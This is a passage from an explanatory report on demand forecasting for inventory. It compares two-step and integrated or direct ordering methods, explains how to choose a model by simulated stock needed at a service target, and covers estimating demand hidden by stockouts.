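With a five-week lead time and the same $\sigma$, raising the weight from 0.033 to 0.356 increases the safety stock by 67%, so the simulation was tuning the stocking rule as well as the forecast. The study did not test the simplest two-step alternative, which is to keep the conventional forecast and adjust each product's safety factor in the same simulation until the product meets the target. That comparison matters because Chin and colleagues found that giving each method its own safety factor removed about half of the link between accuracy and poor service.

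Fitting is also harder. Squared error has a single best pair of settings, but the simulation score had several local optima and large flat areas where the search got stuck, so the researchers started it from many points. The flat areas probably arise because the service level moves in steps. With about 121 training weeks, one more stockout lowers it by 0.8 percentage points, and many small changes to the settings leave the number of stockouts unchanged.

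The forecast for a product changes with the service target and with how the simulation treats unmet demand. Kourentzes and colleagues consider this an advantage because the forecast reflects the stock system it serves. But it is a drawback for a company whose finance team and suppliers also use the forecast.

### Predicting the order itself

Some integrated methods skip the demand forecast. In direct newsvendor learning, a model takes past sales, the weekday, the weather and other data, and outputs the order quantity. Training minimises the pinball loss, so the model learns the demand quantile specified by the newsvendor rule. Unlike a fixed margin, the model's margin can vary. If a bakery's Saturday sales are harder to predict than its Tuesday sales, the model can learn to order 12 loaves above expected demand on Saturdays and 3 above it on Tuesdays.

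Huber (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Support for perishable Goods*, compared direct learning with two-step methods on data from a German bakery chain. The data covered eleven kinds of bread and buns in five stores, with 63 weeks for training and 25 for testing. Unsold goods were waste, and stores could not reorder during the day. The two-step methods forecast average demand and added a margin based on either a normal distribution or the actual distribution of past errors. The table shows costs for a neural network trained on all products and stores, as a percentage above the cheapest method Huber tested at each target.

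| Service target | Two-step, normal distribution | Two-step, past errors | Direct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 60% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 70% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| 95% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 11.2% |

Direct learning saved less than 1% at low targets and cost 11% more at 95%. At that target it avoided stockouts on 95% of days, as intended, so its margins must have been poorly matched to the days that needed them. This is probably because a model learning the 95% quantile depends heavily on the few days when demand exceeded it, about 19 per product and store in the training data. A two-step model learns the pattern of demand from every day and uses the rare days only to set one margin. Huber suspects that tuning the direct model separately for each target would help.

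The choice of forecasting model mattered more than how the margin was added. Exponential smoothing cost about 6% more than the best method, and a forecast of the median for each weekday cost about 30% more. Across products, stores and targets, the typical rank correlation between RMSE and cost was 0.94. Bread and buns sell steadily in a busy bakery, and accuracy and inventory results also matched closely in the studies of regular demand.

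Later comparisons have had mixed results. Van der Haar, Sagaert and Boute (2025) tested direct ordering at three large Belgian food companies and found substantial savings on smoother series but higher costs on erratic and lumpy ones. *A meta analysis of data-driven newsvendor approaches* tested various published models the same way on a large, varied dataset. The results did not support most of the recent papers' claims, and in several cases contradicted them. It attributes this to small private datasets, unshared code and inconsistent benchmarks.

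Integrated systems have nevertheless worked at very large companies. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) cites a system at JD.com that learns to imitate the orders of a planner with perfect foresight, and a buying method that succeeded in experiments at Amazon. Both deal with lead times and leftover stock, which the bakery comparison doesn't include. These companies also have far more sales data to train on than most companies do.

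### What happens when the demand model is wrong

Statistical theory helps explain the mixed results. Suppose a company assumes that demand follows a type of distribution, such as the normal, and must estimate its parameters. A two-step method uses the parameters that make past demand most likely. An integrated method uses the ones that would have given the lowest cost. A company can also skip the assumption and set its order directly from past demand, for example by stocking the level that covered demand in 90% of past weeks.

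*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two-step method, the integrated method and ordering from past demand. When the assumed distribution is nearly right, the two-step method loses the least money and ordering from past demand loses the most. When the assumption is badly wrong, the order reverses. The integrated method falls in between in both cases. Whether an assumption counts as nearly right depends on the noise in the data, so the same flaw in a model matters more as the data grow.

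*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) shows the reversal in a simulation of five products with different average demand but the same variance. The assumed variances ranged from correct to badly wrong. The two-step method did best when the assumed variances were almost correct, and its lead gradually disappeared as they got worse. When they were badly wrong, extra data stopped helping either method that relied on them.

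Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains that when the model is right, the integrated method is less efficient because converting a forecast into a decision discards information. When two forecasts round to the same number of packs, a model trained only on the cost of the order can't learn from the difference between them.

### Balancing accuracy and cost in one forecast

Accuracy and cost can also share the objective. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, published in June 2026, leaves the individual models as they are and changes only how it combines them. Four models each produce a full distribution of demand: a Poisson model, a negative binomial model, and two methods that resample past sales. The combined probability that demand stays at or below $y$ is the weighted average

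$$F(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_iF_i(y)$$

where the weights are at least zero and add up to one. For example, if one model gives a 90% chance that demand is at most 3, another gives 70%, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the combined chance is 82%. The stock level is then the quantile for the service target.

The researchers chose the weights on a stretch of data just before the test period, 56 days for the M5 retail data and six months for the RAF spare parts. They compared five ways of setting them:

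- equal weights;
- the best accuracy, measured on the whole distribution;
- the lowest cost;
- accuracy and cost together;
- accuracy, stock held and shortages as three separate goals.

When there are several goals, usually no single set of weights is best for all of them. A search algorithm tries many sets and keeps those that no other set improves on for one goal without doing worse on another. It then puts the goals on a common scale and selects the set closest to the best value on every goal.

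Each unit short cost 4, 9 or 19 times as much as a unit left over, corresponding to service targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. The table shows the average cost in the test period, and its first row gives the individual model with the lowest cost in hindsight.

| How the forecast was made | M5, 1:4 | M5, 1:9 | M5, 1:19 | RAF, 1:4 | RAF, 1:9 | RAF, 1:19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest single model | 64.6 | 93.9 | 129.1 | 30.8 | 70.9 | 135.1 |
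| Equal weights | 65.6 | 93.9 | 124.5 | 35.5 | 73.1 | 132.7 |
| Accuracy only | 65.5 | 93.9 | 124.9 | 36.2 | 73.8 | 132.5 |
| Cost only | 65.2 | 92.3 | 121.6 | 32.2 | 72.4 | 135.9 |
| Accuracy and cost | 65.4 | 92.4 | 122.3 | 33.9 | 72.7 | 134.4 |
| Accuracy, stock and shortages | 65.8 | 92.5 | 121.9 | 34.1 | 72.5 | 134.2 |

On the M5 data, including cost in the objective helped most when shortages were expensive. At a holding-to-shortage cost ratio of 1:19, the cost-only weights were 2% cheaper than equal weights and 6% cheaper than the best single model. At 1:4, the Poisson model alone was cheapest, and it also had the best average rank across accuracy, cost, stock and shortages.

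At 1:19, adding accuracy to the objective raised the M5 cost by at most 0.5% compared with the cost-only weights, and it reduced the distribution error from 1.75 to about 1.13. The small increase in cost is worthwhile for a company that uses one forecast for several purposes.

On the spare parts at 1:19, the cost-only weights had the highest cost in the table and the accuracy-only weights had the lowest. The cost-only weights seem to have overfit, because a part with a 95% target should run short in about one month in twenty, so six months of data contain hardly any shortages to learn from. At 1:4, the single model with the lowest cost held an average of only 0.2 units, because an 80% quantile is usually zero for parts that rarely sell.

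The combinations mostly differ by a few percent, and the test has no lead time. When the researchers varied the shortage cost by up to 20% either way without changing the forecasts, the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same. A company that knows its shortage cost only roughly could therefore still use the method.

### Which conditions favour each approach

Both sides want to stock the same quantile of demand and judge the result by its cost. They disagree about whether the shared forecast should include the correction. If a company can change its stocking rule, the evidence favours an unbiased forecast plus a margin based on past errors. Direct learning beat this only slightly in the bakery data, and only at service targets that few sellers of durable goods would choose.

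The best reason to raise the forecast is that nobody can adjust the stocking rule. Suppose an item's expected demand over the protection period is 50 units and the true error spread is 20, but the ordering software uses a fixed spread of 10. With a 90% target, the software stocks 63 units, which is enough only 74% of the time. Raising the forecast to 63 increases the stock level to 76, which meets the target. But the forecast now deliberately overstates demand to offset the error in the rule, so if someone later corrects the spread to 20, the stock level will rise to 88 and the company will be overstocked. The company should therefore keep the original forecast, store the adjustment separately, and send the adjusted forecast only to the ordering software.

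When many people use one forecast, the company can publish a full distribution of demand, so that finance can use the mean and the stocking rule can use a quantile. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) argues that such forecasts also let a retailer simulate the effect of a new policy on each item. A model that outputs only an order quantity can't do this, because it doesn't estimate demand.

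Integrated methods or orders based on past demand work better when the demand distribution is poorly known, but only with plenty of data. When Huber cut the training history to 36 days, the cheapest method at a 70% service target was exponential smoothing with a margin based on the normal distribution, ahead of every direct model. *Collective Wisdom* (2025) points out that a company usually can't tell in advance whether its demand model is wrong. It can find out by simulating both methods at its own service target, on sales data not used to fit either one.

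## How can a model be chosen on inventory outcomes without rewarding overstock?

A company that simulates its stock to decide between an integrated and a two-step method can use the same simulation to choose a forecasting model. If it looks only at shortages, it will choose the model that leads to the most stock, just as a forecast of a million units would prevent every stockout. It can avoid this by bringing every model to the same service level and comparing how much stock each one needs.

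### From past forecasts to a choice

1. Choose one service measure and a target before looking at any results. A company that earns its money by completing repairs might use the complete-order fill rate, and a grocer the fill rate in units.
2. Replay each model's past forecasts through the company's own ordering rule, with its real lead times and pack sizes.
3. Repeat the replay with several safety factors to draw a trade-off curve for each model.
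4. Read from each curve how much stock the model needs at the target, and keep the model that needs least.
5. Run the chosen model on a later period with its safety factor fixed, and check that it still meets the target.

The forecasts in step 2 may use only what the company knew on the order date. If a model is trained on later sales, the replay will overstate how well it would have performed.

Chin and colleagues recommend a check before the simulation. A planner adds up each model's errors over the lead time and flags accurate models whose forecasts are too low in total as stockout risks. For models whose forecasts are too high in total, the planner works out the cost of the extra stock. A flagged model needs a closer look, since a larger safety factor may correct the shortfall.

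If planners edit forecasts before ordering, the edited version belongs among the candidates. *To select or to combine?* (2016) compared a commercial program's forecasts for 578 pharmaceutical products with the same forecasts after experts had adjusted them. Costs hardly differed. Picking the version with the lower past error for each product cut costs by up to 3.7%, and a plain average of the two had the lowest cost and error. Picking the version that varied least gave the steadiest orders. That rule worked because both versions were sensible, but it would pick a constant forecast of zero if one were available.

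### An invented example with four models

Suppose a company wants a 95% fill rate and replays four models with the same safety factor, 1.3. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | MASE | Fill rate | Days of inventory | Days needed for a 95.5% fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 91.0% | 24 | 29 |
| B | 0.85 | 95.5% | 30 | 30 |
| C | 0.95 | 97.0% | 41 | 36 |
| D | 0.90 | 95.2% | 36 | 37 |

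A is the most accurate model, but it misses the target at the common safety factor. B, C and D meet it, and B holds the least stock of the three, so B is the best choice. C has the best fill rate and would be the best choice if the company looked only at service, but it holds 11 more days of stock than B.

The last column shows the results when each model gets its own safety factor. For example, raising A's factor to 1.8 brings its fill rate to 95.5% with 29 days of stock. B needs 30 days for the same fill rate, so A is the better choice. C was above the target, so it needs a lower factor, and its stock drops to 36 days.

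A did worse at the common factor because it forecast low, which extra safety stock can correct. Adding stock doesn't always work, as the lowest forecasts in the spare-parts study showed. If A's fill rate had stopped rising at 93%, B would still be the right choice.

A's lead over B is only one day, which could be luck. To test this, the company can draw items at random, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and compare the two models on it. If A needs less stock in only 600 of 1,000 such samples, the evidence for A is weak. Switching models also costs money, so the company might then keep the one it already uses.

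### A service constraint, a total cost or an index

The procedure above chooses the model that meets the target with the least stock. Other ways of scoring the same four models at the common safety factor give different winners.

| Way of scoring | What the company has to know | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Least stock among models that reach 95% | A service target | B |
| Smallest squared gap between achieved service and 95% | A service target | D |
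| Lowest total cost | The costs of holding a unit and of being a unit short | A, B or C, depending on the costs |
| Index that averages relative stock and relative shortages | Weights for the two parts | B, or A if the pool includes a model that never holds stock |

The company can apply the constraint without estimating a shortage cost, though the target implies one. The constraint's weakness is its sharp cut-off. If the company raises its target from 95% to 96% and keeps the common safety factor, B misses the target, C is the only model left, and stock goes up by 11 days. If the company instead retunes each model's safety factor to meet the target, a one-point change moves every model along its curve, and the choice changes only if the curves cross.

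Kourentzes and colleagues used the squared gap to tune a single model, and it worked well. They preferred real costs in principle but noted that the cost of a shortage is hard to obtain. The squared gap is a poor way to choose between models because it ignores how much stock each model needed to reach the target. D would be chosen because it comes closest to 95%, even though it holds six more days of stock than B.

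For total cost, let $r$ be the cost of one unit short divided by the cost of holding one unit for a day. The cost per unit demanded, measured in days of holding, is then

$$\text{cost} = \text{DOI} + r \times \text{stockout rate}$$

A costs 24 + 0.09r and B costs 30 + 0.045r, so B is cheaper once r exceeds about 133 days. C costs 41 + 0.03r and becomes cheaper than B once r exceeds about 733 days. If holding a unit for a year costs 25% of its price, A is cheapest when a lost sale costs less than 9% of the price, C is cheapest when it costs more than 50%, and B is cheapest in between. D is never cheapest, because B has less stock and a higher fill rate. The company therefore needs only a rough estimate of its shortage cost, unless that cost is near 9% or 50% of the price.

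Each model's safety factor should also depend on the shortage cost. Marik and colleagues used no safety stock, so their models ordered the same amounts regardless of the shortage cost. A stocking rule that depended on this cost could have narrowed the gap between their two neural networks.

An index divides each model's stock and stockout rate by the average over all the models, then averages the two ratios. Lower is better, and B scores 0.88, C 0.91, D 1.00 and A 1.21. Adding a fifth model that always forecasts zero, holds no stock and supplies nobody changes the ranking. The fifth model scores worst, but it raises the average stockout rate so much that shortages count for less. A then scores 0.64 and B 0.67, which moves A from last to first.

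Adding a useless candidate shouldn't change the choice between two good ones. The combined score that Petropoulos and colleagues used also divides by averages over the methods tested, so adding a poor method could change how it ranks the others. Dividing by the results of the company's current model instead solves this problem. With the original four models, the index still counts one percentage point of unmet demand as much as about six days of stock, which amounts to a hidden shortage cost.

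For most companies, the constraint with retuned safety factors is the safest default. Total cost is a better criterion when managers can agree on a range for the shortage cost and the same model is cheapest across that range.

### Demand that stockouts hide

The replay needs data on what customers wanted, but most companies record only what they sold. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries at 11 a.m. after selling 100 units, when customers wanted 200. In a replay on recorded sales, a forecast of 100 has no error, no leftovers and a 100% fill rate, while a forecast of 200 has an error of 100 and leaves 100 units on the shelf. The replay therefore scores the forecast of 100 better on accuracy, stock and cost, and equal on service, even though it would cause the same stockout again.

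Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 50,000 hourly sales series for fresh food in 898 stores in China. The stores restocked at about 6 a.m., when fewer than 2% of products were out of stock, but by 8 p.m. 26% were. Forecasting from recorded sales underestimated demand by 7.37%. Estimating the missing demand before forecasting brought the bias close to zero and improved accuracy by 2.73%.

Nobody can observe demand during a stockout, so the researchers tested their estimates by hiding sales from hours when products were in stock. Real stockouts may happen in busier hours, where the estimates would be less reliable.

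They also point out that the public Walmart and Favorita data don't mark stockouts. In the M5 studies in earlier sections, a day with no sales could therefore mean either an empty shelf or no customers, which probably made low forecasts look somewhat better than they were.

A company that records when items were out of stock can leave those periods out. Szabłowski did this in the VN2 contest, where about 10.6% of the weekly observations were marked as out of stock. Every marked week had zero sales, so a week in which an item sold out partway through must have counted as normal. Leaving out only the marked weeks therefore removes the largest errors but not the smaller ones from partial stockouts.

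Without stock records, a company has to guess which days had stockouts. *InvEvolve* (2026), a study that uses language models to write ordering rules, flags a day as a possible stockout if sales are zero or unusually low for that product at that time. It then replaces the sales with an estimate of demand. Some flagged days may simply have had low demand, and raising their sales figures inflates demand and makes the replay favour high forecasts.

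*Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed forecasting system for medicines, uses separate labels for a real zero, a closed shop, an incomplete data feed and a stockout. It stores any estimate of lost demand separately from the sales record, so that someone can check the estimate on its own.

Past weeks with plenty of stock can also help estimate the unrecorded demand from weeks when stock ran out. Suppose a shop stocked 10 units in each of six weeks and sold 4, 6, 8, 10, 10 and 10. In four other weeks it stocked 20 and sold 5, 9, 14 and 18. If the planner treats sales as demand, demand appears to have been 10 or less in eight of the ten weeks, so 10 units would meet an 80% cycle service target.

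The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which statisticians developed for survival data, treats the three sold-out weeks as "10 or more":

1. Demand was below 10 in five weeks out of ten, so those levels get half the probability.
2. The other half belongs to higher demand. The only weeks that show what higher demand looks like are the ones with 14 and 18, so each gets a quarter.
3. Demand is at most 14 with a probability of 75% and at most 18 with a probability of 100%, so an 80% target needs 18 units.

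The stock level nearly doubles. If the shop had never held more than 10 units, its records would contain no information about demand above 10, however many weeks it had recorded. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) calculates this effect for a newsvendor who relies on past sales. Without any periods of high stock, the worst-case extra cost of the Kaplan–Meier method stopped falling after a few tens of observations. With 50 observations, replacing one with a period of deliberately high stock cut that cost by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%.

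These are worst cases over all possible demand patterns, so typical savings are probably smaller. The calculations also cover only one period with no leftover stock. Still, the result suggests that a company could improve the test cheaply by overstocking a sample of items for a few weeks before comparing models. This would show how much customers buy when the items don't run out.

### Starting stock, test length and averages

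Starting stock can determine the result of a short test. The spare-parts replay started every part above its usual stock, and with a six-month lead time the excess takes about six months to sell off, which is half of a one-year test. Fukuhara and colleagues gave every truck part the same starting stock, price and lead time. Their simulator is free to use, but a company would have to enter its own values.

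VN2 treated contestants fairly by giving them all the same starting stock and orders in transit. No contestant's new orders could arrive before the third of the eight weeks, so everyone had the same costs in the first two. A company can start its replay from real stock records and leave the first protection period out of the score.

Short tests also make service figures unreliable. If an item's true cycle service level is 95%, the figure measured over 52 weeks typically misses by about three percentage points. *To select or to combine?* used only 15 test periods per product. A product whose true service level is exactly 99% has an 86% chance of showing no shortage in 15 periods. Pooling hundreds of items helps, but it helps less when a holiday or promotion affects many of them at once. The test should also cover the busiest season.

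A high average fill rate can include items with very low ones. If 90 items have a fill rate of 98% and ten have 68%, the average is exactly 95%. Szabłowski warns that a single buffer setting can do well on total cost while a few products do poorly, and suggests setting it separately for groups of products. The company can also report how many items fall below a minimum fill rate, such as 85%. In the spare-parts study, though, the average was a good guide, since the methods ranked in nearly the same order by share of orders completed as by share of fleets that reached their target, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

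Trying many models and settings on the same history is a form of overfitting. Suppose 50 models are equally good, but luck moves each one's measured stock up or down by about 3%. The model with the least measured stock will show about 7% less than the average, and this advantage will vanish in the next period.

Tuning a separate safety factor for each item adds to the problem, because a year of weekly data with a 95% target should give each item only two or three stockouts to tune on. One factor per model, or per group of similar items, is more reliable. The later period in step 5 protects against both problems if the company uses it only once. If the company changes the model and tests again on the same weeks, those weeks become part of the tuning.

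### Published cases from 2025 and 2026

In *Optimizing Demand Forecasting*, Zotic, Dinu and Roman (2025) tested 26 forecasting methods on thousands of products from a retailer of heating, plumbing and construction goods, and picked a method for each product. They stopped using RMSE because selecting by it sometimes led to a flat forecast for a product with large monthly swings. They replaced it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with actual demand. An adjusted version penalises under-forecasting more than over-forecasting. A search algorithm then set the safety stock and reorder points.

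Their method considers inventory only after choosing the model, so stock results don't affect the choice. The reason for dropping RMSE is also weak. If the monthly swings are random, a flat line is the best forecast of average demand, and a model that imitates the swings will put them in the wrong months. A planner needs to know the size of the swings to set safety stock, and a good forecast distribution provides that.

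The baseline method was best for only 2.7% of fast-selling, high-margin products and 4% of the middle group. The paper uses this to argue for using many methods, but if all 26 methods were equally good, the baseline would come first for about 4% of products by luck. The baseline was best for 22.3% of slow sellers, which suggests that a simple method is hard to beat when there is little sales history.

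In VN2, a lost sale cost as much as holding a unit for five weeks, so r was 35 days. An item with a 20% margin and a holding cost of 25% a year has an r of about 290 days. VN2's shortage penalty was therefore low compared with that of ordinary durable goods, and model A would win the invented example under VN2's costs, even though its fill rate is 91%.

The winning entry shows that a company doesn't have to choose everything on cost. Szabłowski picked the settings of the forecasting model by MAE and used simulated cost only to size the buffer. The stock target for the delivery week was

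$$\text{target} = \text{forecast} + 0.97\,\phi\sqrt{\text{forecast}}$$

where 0.97 is the safety factor that follows from the contest's costs, and $\phi$ is the setting tuned on cost. With $\phi = 1$, a forecast of 16 units gets a buffer of about 4. Tuning one number across 599 items leaves little room for overfitting, even though the tuning period was only about 14 weeks. Szabłowski recommends a period that includes the relevant seasons.

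The winner's total cost was €3,763, 13.2% below the organisers' benchmark of €4,334. The benchmark combined a 13-week moving average with a rule that kept four weeks of stock. Because the winner used a different forecast and a different rule, we can't tell how much each contributed to the saving. Running the benchmark's forecast through the winner's ordering rule would separate their effects.

Large retailers also describe their forecasting projects in terms of inventory. Stroh (2026), in *Macy's rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool*, reported that the American department store chain was extending an AI addition to its replenishment forecasts from a pilot to wider use. Macy's stated aims were better in-stock levels and more efficient inventory, which trade off against each other because a retailer can raise in-stock levels by buying more. To judge such a tool, managers need to compare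 both in-stock levels and inventory efficiency in the pilot stores with those in similar stores without it over the same weeks.
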